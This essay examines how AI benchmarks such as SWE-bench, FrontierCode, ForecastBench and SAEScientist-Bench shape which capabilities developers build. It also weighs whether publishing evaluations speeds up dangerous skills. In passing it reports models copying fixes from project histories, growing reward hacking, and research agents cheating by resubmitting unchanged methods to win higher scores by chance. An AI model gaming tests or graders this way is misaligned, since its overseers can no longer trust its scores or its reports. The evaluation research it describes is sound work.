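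GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so much of the increase came from removing flawed tasks.

Verified scores then became standard in announcements of leading models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score reached 74.9% within about a year and 80.9% six months later. The rise alone doesn't show that the test directed anyone's effort, because better models would have scored higher anyway. Many of the coding environments that developers buy for RL share SWE-bench's design, in which a project is restored to its state before a fix, and this is a more specific sign of influence. But the design is a fairly obvious way to make coding tasks, so someone might well have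 thought of it without SWE-bench.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- 35.5% had tests that demanded particular details, such as a function name that the issue never gave, and so rejected correct solutions.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the issue didn't ask for.
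- 5.1% had other problems.

One estimate implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. If the other 418 are sound, a model that can't solve any of the flawed ones could score at most about 84%. The best model scored 80.9%, which left little room to improve. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate that only 5–10% of the tasks had errors.

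Models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and each could reproduce details of some fixes or task descriptions from memory.

This leak is only weak evidence that SWE-bench influenced training. The tasks come from popular open-source projects, and developers would probably have included that code in their pretraining data even without the benchmark.

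### The successors: SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierCode

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and warns that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities. The warning is evidence from a leading developer that scores influence what its researchers work on.

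An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. If 24% are unsolvable, a model could legitimately solve at most 76%, less than the best reported score. Weak tests, lucky guesses and cheating could each explain part of the difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

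Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, launched FrontierCode in June 2026 to test whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Earlier tests had not measured this. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The grader checks whether the code works, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated files alone. It also runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero.

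In one task, the model has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for only the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was the same, so an ordinary test of it would have missed the problem. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there.

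Opus 4.8 had the best scores at launch, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These were much lower than the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro, as one would expect if developers had concentrated on passing tests and neglected the other qualities of good code. But Cognition also chose difficult tasks and graded them more strictly, which could also explain the lower scores. Comparing how quickly several generations of models improved on the functional tests and on the checks for style and scope would be more informative.

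Cognition hasn't published FrontierCode's tasks, to keep them out of training data, but it lets all model developers use the evaluation in the hope of advancing progress. It released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The next month, Anthropic's release announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, listed a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. It is too early to say whether the benchmark has improved the code that models write, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page still rates the previous version "Not enough info".

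### Tasks that are easy to check

SWE-bench was practical because a program could check the answers, which RL also requires. Wei generalizes this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), starting from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take a long time to solve but only moments to check. Engineers need years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Verifying every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

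Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Verification is easiest when:

- there is an objectively right answer
- each check takes only seconds
- many answers can go through the check at once
- the result closely matches the real quality of the answer
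- the check can rank answers by quality, and doesn't just pass or fail them

People can also make a task easier to verify, as an answer key does for a mathematics problem and SWE-bench did for fixing bugs. A benchmark author may therefore do much of the work needed for RL without intending to.

Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, an investor's commentary on a talk by Wei, argues that the law explains why AI can be superhuman at competition mathematics but struggle to translate Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. The Tlingit example isn't very convincing, because there is also very little Tlingit text to learn from. The law fits RL better than pretraining, since models learned to write a fluent condolence letter from pretraining without anyone grading their attempts. The evidence for the law is also somewhat selective, because progress is easiest to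 see on tasks that are easy to check.

Shunyu Yao, who helped create SWE-bench, argues in his essay *The Second Half* (2025) that for most of AI's history the important work was inventing methods, and benchmarks were used to compare them. Now, he says, one general recipe of pretraining, scale and reasoning works on so many problems that choosing the right problem matters more. Yao thinks AI's economic impact has been disappointing despite high benchmark scores because the tests differ from real work. In most benchmarks, an agent works alone and starts each task afresh, whereas an engineer talks to colleagues and gradually gets to know the code.

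If Wei and Yao are both right, deciding what to make checkable is one of the most influential choices in AI. But if the recipe works on almost any benchmark, it didn't depend on any particular one, so developers might have found it at about the same time without SWE-bench.

### Ideas that score badly at first

Benchmarks may also slow progress by discouraging work that doesn't yet raise a score. In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue this by analogy with exaptation in biology, where a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes important for another. For example, bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Research ideas can also find unexpected uses, but only if someone keeps working on them in the meantime. Lotfi and colleagues call the loss of such ideas an "exaptation tax".

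They think benchmarks impose this tax in three ways. Competing for high scores takes a lot of computation and engineering, which excludes some researchers. Those who remain tend to choose problems where they can make steady, measurable gains. And a new idea has to compete immediately with older methods that people have spent years tuning.

Machine translation is one of the better examples of how benchmarks direct developers' effort. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until about 2014. Neural networks in general lost ground to support vector machines, another machine-learning method, which did better on the benchmarks of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Neural networks later became the basis of nearly all modern AI.

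It's unclear how much of this delay benchmarks caused. As Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, neural translation became competitive only once there was enough data and computing power, so the benchmarks of 2000 may have accurately measured what worked at the time. Benchmarks also helped neural networks return, since a clear win on ImageNet in 2012 persuaded much of the field. The delay did harm only if more research in the lean years would have brought success sooner, which is plausible but hard to prove.

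Lotfi and colleagues also respond to the objection that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost, and that every example they give eventually succeeded. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which ones will matter. They also cite evidence that AI research has become narrower, though they accept that computing costs and the growing role of industry contributed. These points justify some precautions, such as judging some papers on novelty alone, but they don't show how large the loss is.

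The concern that benchmarks will misdirect research is greatest for AI safety. People disagree about what it means for a system to be aligned or interpretable, whereas the question of whether a photograph contains a bird has a definite answer. A popular benchmark could fix a definition of alignment or interpretability too early, because researchers would start improving their scores before anyone had shown that the benchmark measured the right thing.

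### Would the same capabilities have arrived anyway?

The opposing view is that benchmarks mostly record progress that has other causes. More computation and better training methods improve many skills at once, which would explain why scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Coding agents are also in high demand, especially from programmers at AI companies. Andrej Karpathy, in a review of 2025 quoted on hsu.cy (2025), attributes most of that year's progress to much longer RL runs on models of about the same size. His account is consistent with both views. RL is a general method that no single benchmark produced, but developers could use it only where they could score the results.

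To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare a pair of skills that are about equally valuable to customers and equally easy to check. Skill A gets a prominent public benchmark and skill B doesn't. The researchers measure both with private tests, for a year before the benchmark appears and a year after:

benchmark effect = (A's gain after − A's gain before) − (B's gain after − B's gain before)

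Suppose both skills improve by 10 points in the year before the benchmark's release. In the year after, A improves by 30 points and B by 22, so progress sped up by 20 points on A and 12 on B. Since B had no benchmark, the benchmark's effect on A is 20 − 12 = 8 points. This is probably an underestimate, because some of what models learn from practising A will also help with B. For SWE-bench, skill A would be fixing bugs, and skill B could be moving a program to a new version of a library, which programmers also need and tests can also check.

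Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' work on question formats comes close to this comparison. Newer models had a clear advantage only when the questions had lettered options. Better general methods should have helped with full answers too, and few customers need a model that is good at choosing between A, B, C and D, so the most likely cause is that developers had prepared their models for tests like MMLU. This is strong evidence that benchmarks influence training, but it covers only a question format that has little value in itself.

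Models would likely have become good at coding without SWE-bench, because demand was strong and answers were easy to check. The benchmark probably had more effect on which coding skills developed first. It rewarded small fixes that passed a project's tests, and in mid-2026 the best models were still much less reliable at writing code a maintainer would accept.

### Emotionally appropriate writing as a test

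In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter suggests a useful comparison, a skill that has customers but no good benchmark. He works on AI tools for patients and has repeatedly seen language models write things that patients would find upsetting or inappropriate. He tried to get support for a benchmark of how well models avoid this, but failed. The problem seems circular to him, because few people want to measure the skill, which makes it seem less important, so even fewer want to measure it.

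Reiter reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was noticeably better at this kind of writing, and that people he spoke to found it significantly better for some uses with patients. This supports the view that general progress improves skills whether or not a benchmark measures them. But GPT-4.5 scored below the earlier o1 on the version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Kaplan used to criticise loss limits. A developer who relied on such an index could have undervalued GPT-4.5's strengths.

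Reiter also points out that very few people use language models to solve mathematics problems, although mathematics benchmarks are among the most popular. This counts against the view that developers simply follow customer demand. But developers may also have worked on mathematics because it was a convenient place to develop RL methods that they could then use for other tasks.

Evidence on emotional writing is so far mostly impressions. Researchers could get better evidence by asking patients and nurses to compare replies from several generations of models to the same private messages, such as a question about a worrying scan, without knowing which model wrote which reply. If emotional writing had improved much more slowly than mathematics, that would fit the claim that benchmarks direct effort, but it would fit Wei's law equally well, because good emotional writing is hard to verify whether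 or not anyone publishes a benchmark for it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by releasing the benchmark in two stages. They would first publish only the models' scores and keep the messages and the grading method private. If progress sped up, the cause would probably be competition for a good score. Later they would give developers the grader and a set of practice messages. If progress sped up only then, the main obstacle had been that developers had no way to check the answers.

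## Using evaluations to speed up chosen beneficial capabilities

If a benchmark can influence which skills developers work on first, someone could write one to speed up a skill they think the world needs. This would be a form of differential AI development, which means deliberately making some AI capabilities arrive earlier relative to others. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that slowing down risky capabilities is usually harder than speeding up beneficial ones, because other developers can fill the gap, whereas anyone can start building something useful without permission.

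### The argument and a timing example

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, are mainly concerned with existential risks, such as human extinction. Applied to evaluations, their argument has four premises:

1. Some AI capabilities reduce these risks.
2. People can change when those capabilities arrive.
3. Evaluations and datasets are one way to do it.
4. Even a small change in timing can matter, because it can change which of two capabilities comes first.

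For the first premise, they list tools for understanding what is happening (such as forecasting), reaching agreements (such as automated negotiation) and addressing specific dangers (such as AI that does safety research). Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* has a similar list that adds policy analysis, ethical deliberation and rapid education for decision-makers. BlueDot Impact asks for evaluations in safety research, cyber defence, pandemic preparedness and information integrity. It estimates that about half the evaluations developers publish with new models measure general capabilities and the other half measure dangerous ones, so almost none measure how well a model could protect people. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that better coordination tools could also help a small group take power.

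The second premise is mostly a judgement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt guess that people could bring forward the most profitable applications by only a few weeks or months, and neglected ones by many months or even years.

They give two reasons for the third premise. A metric allows automated learning, as when AlphaGo improved by playing Go against itself, and it can give developers a target. The history of SWE-bench modestly supports this, since the benchmark probably affected which coding skills came first, and the argument here is about order.

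To see how the fourth premise works, suppose that a new kind of attack will become possible in month 16 and the defence against it in month 18. The defence's lead is

lead = (threat date − spillover) − (defence date − speed-up)

where spillover is the number of months by which work on the defence also brings the threat forward.

| Case | Defence | Threat | Lead | Chance that the defence comes first |
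|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | Month 18 | Month 16 | −2 months | 37% |
| Three-month speed-up | Month 15 | Month 16 | +1 month | 57% |
| Three-month speed-up, two months of spillover | Month 15 | Month 14 | −1 month | 43% |

Speeding up the defense by three months would make it arrive before the threat, unless the same work also brings the threat forward by two months. People would then be exposed for one month instead of two, but the exposure would start two months earlier, when they may be less prepared in other ways.

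The last column accounts for uncertainty in the dates by assuming that the true lead is normally distributed around the estimate, with a standard deviation of six months. Under this assumption, the speed-up raises the chance that the defence comes first by 20 percentage points without spillover and by 6 points with it.

Spillover is a serious possibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for finding software vulnerabilities may also help attackers exploit them. A defence is useful only once people have installed it, so a one-month lead may not be enough.

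*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because it would have to work well enough in every relevant field. If there were five fields, each with an independent 80% chance that the defence came first, the chance of being first in all five would be 33%. This is a good argument against relying on defensive technology alone, but a weaker one against speeding up any one defence, since raising one of those chances still lowers the total risk.

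### Forecasting

The best evidence so far comes from forecasting. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, consists of questions about the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and a program generates the other half from data such as share prices.

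The grader is a formula called the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while an overconfident 90% scores 0.25.

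The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable, and the institute had already listed it as a caveat.

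A tournament series called FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids this problem by having professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each season, where 0 means they did equally well:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
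| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the latest season is far too small to be significant, though four of the ten individually beat every bot.

It's less clear how much the AI systems add to what people already know. For questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, which is roughly the crowd's probability on that day. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, copying the price shown would have scored about 71. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. ForecastBench's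 own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. A government would most want AI forecasts on questions that have no market, so the score without a price may be more relevant.

Training a model on forecasting questions improves its forecasts. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, the forecasting company Mantic describes using RL to train gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, with the Brier score as the reward. The model's score on a Metaculus test set rose from 38.6 to 45.8, which moved it from below all the leading models tested to marginally above them. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's research reports and forecasting tools, the gain was about 3 points instead of 7. The Brier score also suits RL because two attempts almost never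 get exactly the same reward, so the model can learn from nearly every group of attempts.

Other papers report similar results. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score by 27%. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used RL on about 2,100 Polymarket questions to train a small Qwen model to search for its own evidence. The model effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 against 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) shows how to generate training questions from daily news, so the supply doesn't depend on prediction markets.

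The evidence about the largest developers is weaker. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report that xAI entered a preview version of Grok 4.20 in ForecastBench, gave it xAI's standard search and coding tools, and averaged eight forecasts. This shows that xAI was interested in the score, but not that it trained the model to raise it. Mantic wrote that, as far as it knew, nobody had explicitly trained the general models in the most successful forecasting systems to forecast.

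*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. This roughly indicates how much sooner dedicated work can produce a capability, and it is twice the speed-up in the timing example. But the benchmarks were only partly responsible, because the specialised systems also had commercial funding, and most of them use general models, whose improvement has driven most of the progress.

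### Cyber defence

Many of the best-known security evaluations test attacks, perhaps partly because attacks are easy to grade. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and a program can simply check the text against the right answer. Defenders, by contrast, have to notice an intrusion, work out what happened and repair the damage without breaking anything else.

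*SecRespond* (2026) tests how well an agent responds to a break-in. The agent gets a snapshot of a compromised machine's disk, investigates it, and writes a report on how to detect the attack and repair the damage. The benchmark divides incident response into separate skills and gives each one a list of checkpoints, such as naming the account the intruder used or finding the program they left behind to get back in. Developers could use these checkpoints to see whether a model is bad at investigating or at recommending repairs, and to give it partial credit during RL.

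Other suites cover different parts of the job. CyberSOCEval tests how well models interpret malware analyses and threat reports, and ExCyTIn-Bench tests how well agents investigate alerts using security logs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) evaluates both attacking and defending agents on cost as well as success. Cost matters a lot for defence. If an agent costs $5 per alert, a company with 10,000 alerts a day would spend $50,000 a day checking them, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once.

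It is less clear than in forecasting whether any leading developer has trained on these suites or changed its plans because of them. Progress on attacks has been easier to see, as with the jump in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws.

The choice of task also affects how much the training could help attackers. BlueDot Impact wants suites that go beyond penetration testing, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses. A model trained on penetration testing would learn to break into systems. Training it to investigate a disk from an already compromised machine should help attackers less, though they could still learn what investigators look for.

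### Alignment and interpretability research

SAEScientist-Bench, one of the clearest suites for safety research, tests whether agents can find the best feature for a concept inside a Gemma model. It has 20 tasks, and Tan and colleagues average three measures into an overall score. Kimi K3 scored 65.8, Claude Opus 5 65.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 65.0, but the order of these top three means little because their scores varied by up to about 2 points between runs. The expert reference scored 85.6. The agents could design sensible comparisons but frequently misinterpreted the measurements.

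The best evidence that a developer has used evaluations in this way comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. The researchers chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each, they gathered three to five benchmarks and asked AI agents to invent training methods that improved the scores.

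The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and saw its score. They couldn't use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. For each benchmark, the grader calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the distance on three benchmarks averages 63%, but its geometric mean is only 43%, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark to score well. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's general ability.

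For all ten problems, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, since methods that agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalize.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their ideas and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably benefited from luck.

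In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8. This result also needs caution, because Sonnet was optimising for that same audit, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the ten problems are only part of alignment.

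These benchmarks gave Claude, which could already do research, a goal to work toward, but they didn't make it a better researcher. That may be enough for the timing argument, which depends on when a solution arrives. A good suite could bring that date forward without any change to the agent's weights. This approach does need a way to stop cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

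### Would the market do it anyway?

One objection is that companies will build any useful capability as soon as they can sell it. If a company would have released an equivalent suite four months later, a charity that funds one now brings the capability forward by at most about four months. The charity's money may also displace private investment, so progress soon returns to where it would have been. Automation could later make the work very cheap to repeat.

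Forethought accepts all of this but thinks funders can still have some influence. The market may take a year or two to adjust, and a temporary lead is enough if it comes at a critical time. Funders can also choose capabilities with few paying customers, or work that is slow to automate because it needs human input or biological experiments. And they can favor work that will stay useful as models change, such as a good dataset, which can be used to train or test later models. A harness written for one model may be obsolete within a year.

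This reply is more convincing for some fields than for others. Forecasting already has several start-ups and two active public benchmarks, so another general forecasting benchmark would probably change little. Companies will also pay for incident response. Interpretability has fewer customers outside the AI companies, though those companies have reasons to want it.

### General ability under a safety label

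BlueDot Impact warns against measuring "general capabilities dressed up in safety language". For example, it considers better Python coding a general skill, but says that better use of TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, removes a specific obstacle to safety work.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to check for this problem. They collected the scores of 24 base models and 22 chat models on 14 general benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and put each benchmark on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A model's general capability score is then a weighted sum:

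capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₄z₁₄

where z₁ is the model's standardised score on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of benchmarks that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Benchmarks that rise and fall together with many others get more weight. This one number accounted for 72% of the variation among base models and 71% among chat models.

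They then calculated the correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. A positive number means that more capable models are safer on that benchmark, and a negative one that they are less safe. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Making sound moral judgements | 0.80 |
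| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text-based games | 0.46 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not relying on stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.73 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.87 |

A team that reported a higher TruthfulQA score as progress in safety might therefore only have made its model more capable. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report this correlation, and that researchers spend more time on problems that general progress won't solve.

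A high correlation means that the problem will probably shrink as models improve, which is good news but also a reason to work on something else. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is useful, since a very noisy test would also have one.

The check is harder to interpret for beneficial capabilities, because a good interpretability researcher needs general ability. The correlation of 0.8 between SAEScientist-Bench and a general index is based on at most ten agents, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. Benchmarks also rank models much more alike once every model has had the same practice, so almost any suite might then look like a test of general ability.

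Correlations between existing models also can't show the effects of training on a suite, which determine spillover. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on the suite and another on an ordinary mixture of tasks, using the same amount of computation. Suppose the first copy gains 20 points on interpretability and 3 on cyberattacks, while the second gains 5 and 3. Then the suite has sped up interpretability without giving attackers extra help. If the first copy had gained 15 points on cyberattacks, the suite would have sped up both. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say that the ideal metric has little spillover, but that a suite with some spillover can still be worthwhile if it helps the chosen skill more.

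### Skills without a reliable grader

Some of the most sought-after skills, including philosophy, negotiation and research judgement, are hard to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The difficult ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves.

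Training on human ratings doesn't solve this. If reviewers catch obvious mistakes but miss subtle ones, training removes only the obvious ones, so the work's persuasiveness improves more than its accuracy. Combining evidence, for example, is difficult. Ten experiments might each suggest that a model is safe, but if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent results. A reviewer who overlooks the shared assumption would reward overconfidence.

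Bowkis and colleagues say developers could either train models on tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over, or help human judges, for example by splitting a hard question into easier parts. They think neither approach is ready for alignment research.

Partial solutions exist for some of these skills. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict whether a research idea will work before anyone runs the experiment. This turns part of research judgement into a forecasting problem that evaluators can grade with the Brier score, but it doesn't measure whether the question was worth asking.

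A negotiation suite could use simulated parties whose private preferences the evaluator has written down. Suppose a buyer cares mostly about early delivery and a seller mostly about price. A program could check whether both would prefer a different deal to the model's, such as one with earlier delivery at a higher price. But real negotiators often don't know exactly what they want, and they may not trust each other or the model.

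Philosophy is harder to evaluate. An evaluator could plant an error in an argument and see whether the model finds it, but this tests only error-finding, and the most important errors may be ones nobody has noticed yet. In METR's recent tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so they aren't yet a good substitute for human judges.

Even forecasting has this problem in the cases that matter most for policy. A government deciding whether to pass a law wants to compare what would happen with and without it, but only one of these outcomes will occur. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This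 lets them check answers to causal questions, although a model that predicts the effects of decisions well in the game may not do so in a real economy.

### Getting developers to use a suite

Few published benchmarks come into wide use, so even a good suite could have no effect. BlueDot Impact advises publicising the suite, making it quick to run and offering to help companies interpret the results. It also suggests selling the tasks as RL environments. A team could show a company a small sample and, if the company is interested, sell it a first batch of about 100 problems. BlueDot Impact thinks two people could write that many in a month of very hard work. A company that pays for tasks is more likely to train on them, but that training makes the suite useless as an independent test unless the team keeps some tasks back.

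Governments could provide a stronger incentive. Forethought suggests grants, prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy access to a capability once someone has built it. For example, a government might promise $50 million for the first system that solves 80% of a set of incident-response tasks. If those tasks were public, the government might mostly be paying for training on those particular tasks, so payment should depend on new tasks that the companies haven't seen.

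Outsiders can also do much of the work themselves. Cassi's forecasting system is a harness around other companies' models, and Mantic trained an open-weight model through a commercial training service. Neither needed a leading developer to change its plans. A government agency or charity could do the same with its own suite if it could find an open model good enough to start from.

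## When evaluations speed up capabilities that may be dangerous

The methods that can lead developers to build a beneficial skill sooner work just as well on a dangerous one. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether AI agents could speed up AI research, because progress might then become too fast for people to supervise. The evaluator writes tasks such as making a small training run finish sooner, with a grader that times the run and checks that the resulting model is as good as before. These tasks are a useful test because the skill matters and a program can score it, but developers look for the same qualities in an RL environment. Training on these tasks would make a developer's agents better at speeding up AI research, which is what the evaluator was worried about.

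The answer key to a test of misuse can also be dangerous by itself. If a suite asks why an experiment with a virus failed, the correct answers amount to a troubleshooting guide that a person could use without any AI.

### What an evaluator can release

An evaluator can publish some parts of its work and keep others back:

| What the evaluator publishes | What outsiders learn | What a developer gains |
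|---|---|---|
| That some model can do the task | That it is time to prepare | Confidence that the goal is reachable |
| The score | How reliable the ability is and how fast it is improving | A target, and a comparison with rivals |
| The elicitation method | How much help the model needed | A better harness or prompt |
| The tasks | Whether the test measures what it is supposed to | Practice problems, and a list of the skills that matter |
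| The grader | Whether right answers pass and wrong ones fail | A reward for RL, often reusable on new tasks |

The rows are ordered roughly from least to most useful for a developer, with exceptions. An elicitation method needs no training, so anyone can use it the same day. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games were harmless, but a similar discovery about hacking would immediately help attackers. Withholding the grader offers little protection when success is easy to recognise. For example, a developer who has tasks about breaking into a computer can see whether the break-in worked. Withholding it protects more when the grader is a rubric that took experts months to write.

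The gain also depends on who the developer is. A leading company that buys tens of thousands of tasks a month would gain little from another 50, unless those 50 covered a field for which nobody sells tasks. A small company, or a criminal fine-tuning an open-weight model, might benefit much more.

### Christiano's argument for sharing

Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that evaluators should publish their tasks, results, descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements in how agents work. He accepted that this could attract more investment to AI but thought it would still reduce the risk. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, and he wrote down his views at the request of its evaluations team, which later became METR.

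Christiano began by claiming that faster progress on agents might not be bad. Agents of that time, such as AutoGPT, combined a harness that broke a goal into steps people could read with a model that did each step roughly as a person would. He thought such a system was safer than an equally capable one that did more of the work inside a single large model. He also thought agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

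This part now looks the least accurate. One commenter replied that developers would probably train agents end to end, using RL on complicated environments. Christiano expected such training to make "at most marginal differences". RL has since produced much of the improvement in reasoning models, and reward hacking has become a serious problem. Christiano correctly expected written reasoning and tools to become more important.

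His next claim was that progress made now partly replaces progress that would have come later. If companies spent billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on agents, cheap improvements to agents would pile up until someone made them all at once. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. Measured in present-day days,

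net effect = (days given back × value of a later day) − days lost now

With his figures, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the two effects cancel out. He thought policy work would benefit even more from having the time later, which would make the result positive.

The sum looks worse in 2026. Developers now spend so much on RL environments that agents are no longer neglected, and Christiano expected heavily funded areas to give back less time, or even to lose more time later. If the amount given back fell to 0.2 days, the result would be 0.2 × 2 − 1 = −0.6. If AI is already speeding up AI research, the present may also be part of the valuable later period he had in mind. But companies that already spend this much are less likely to spend more because of one evaluation.

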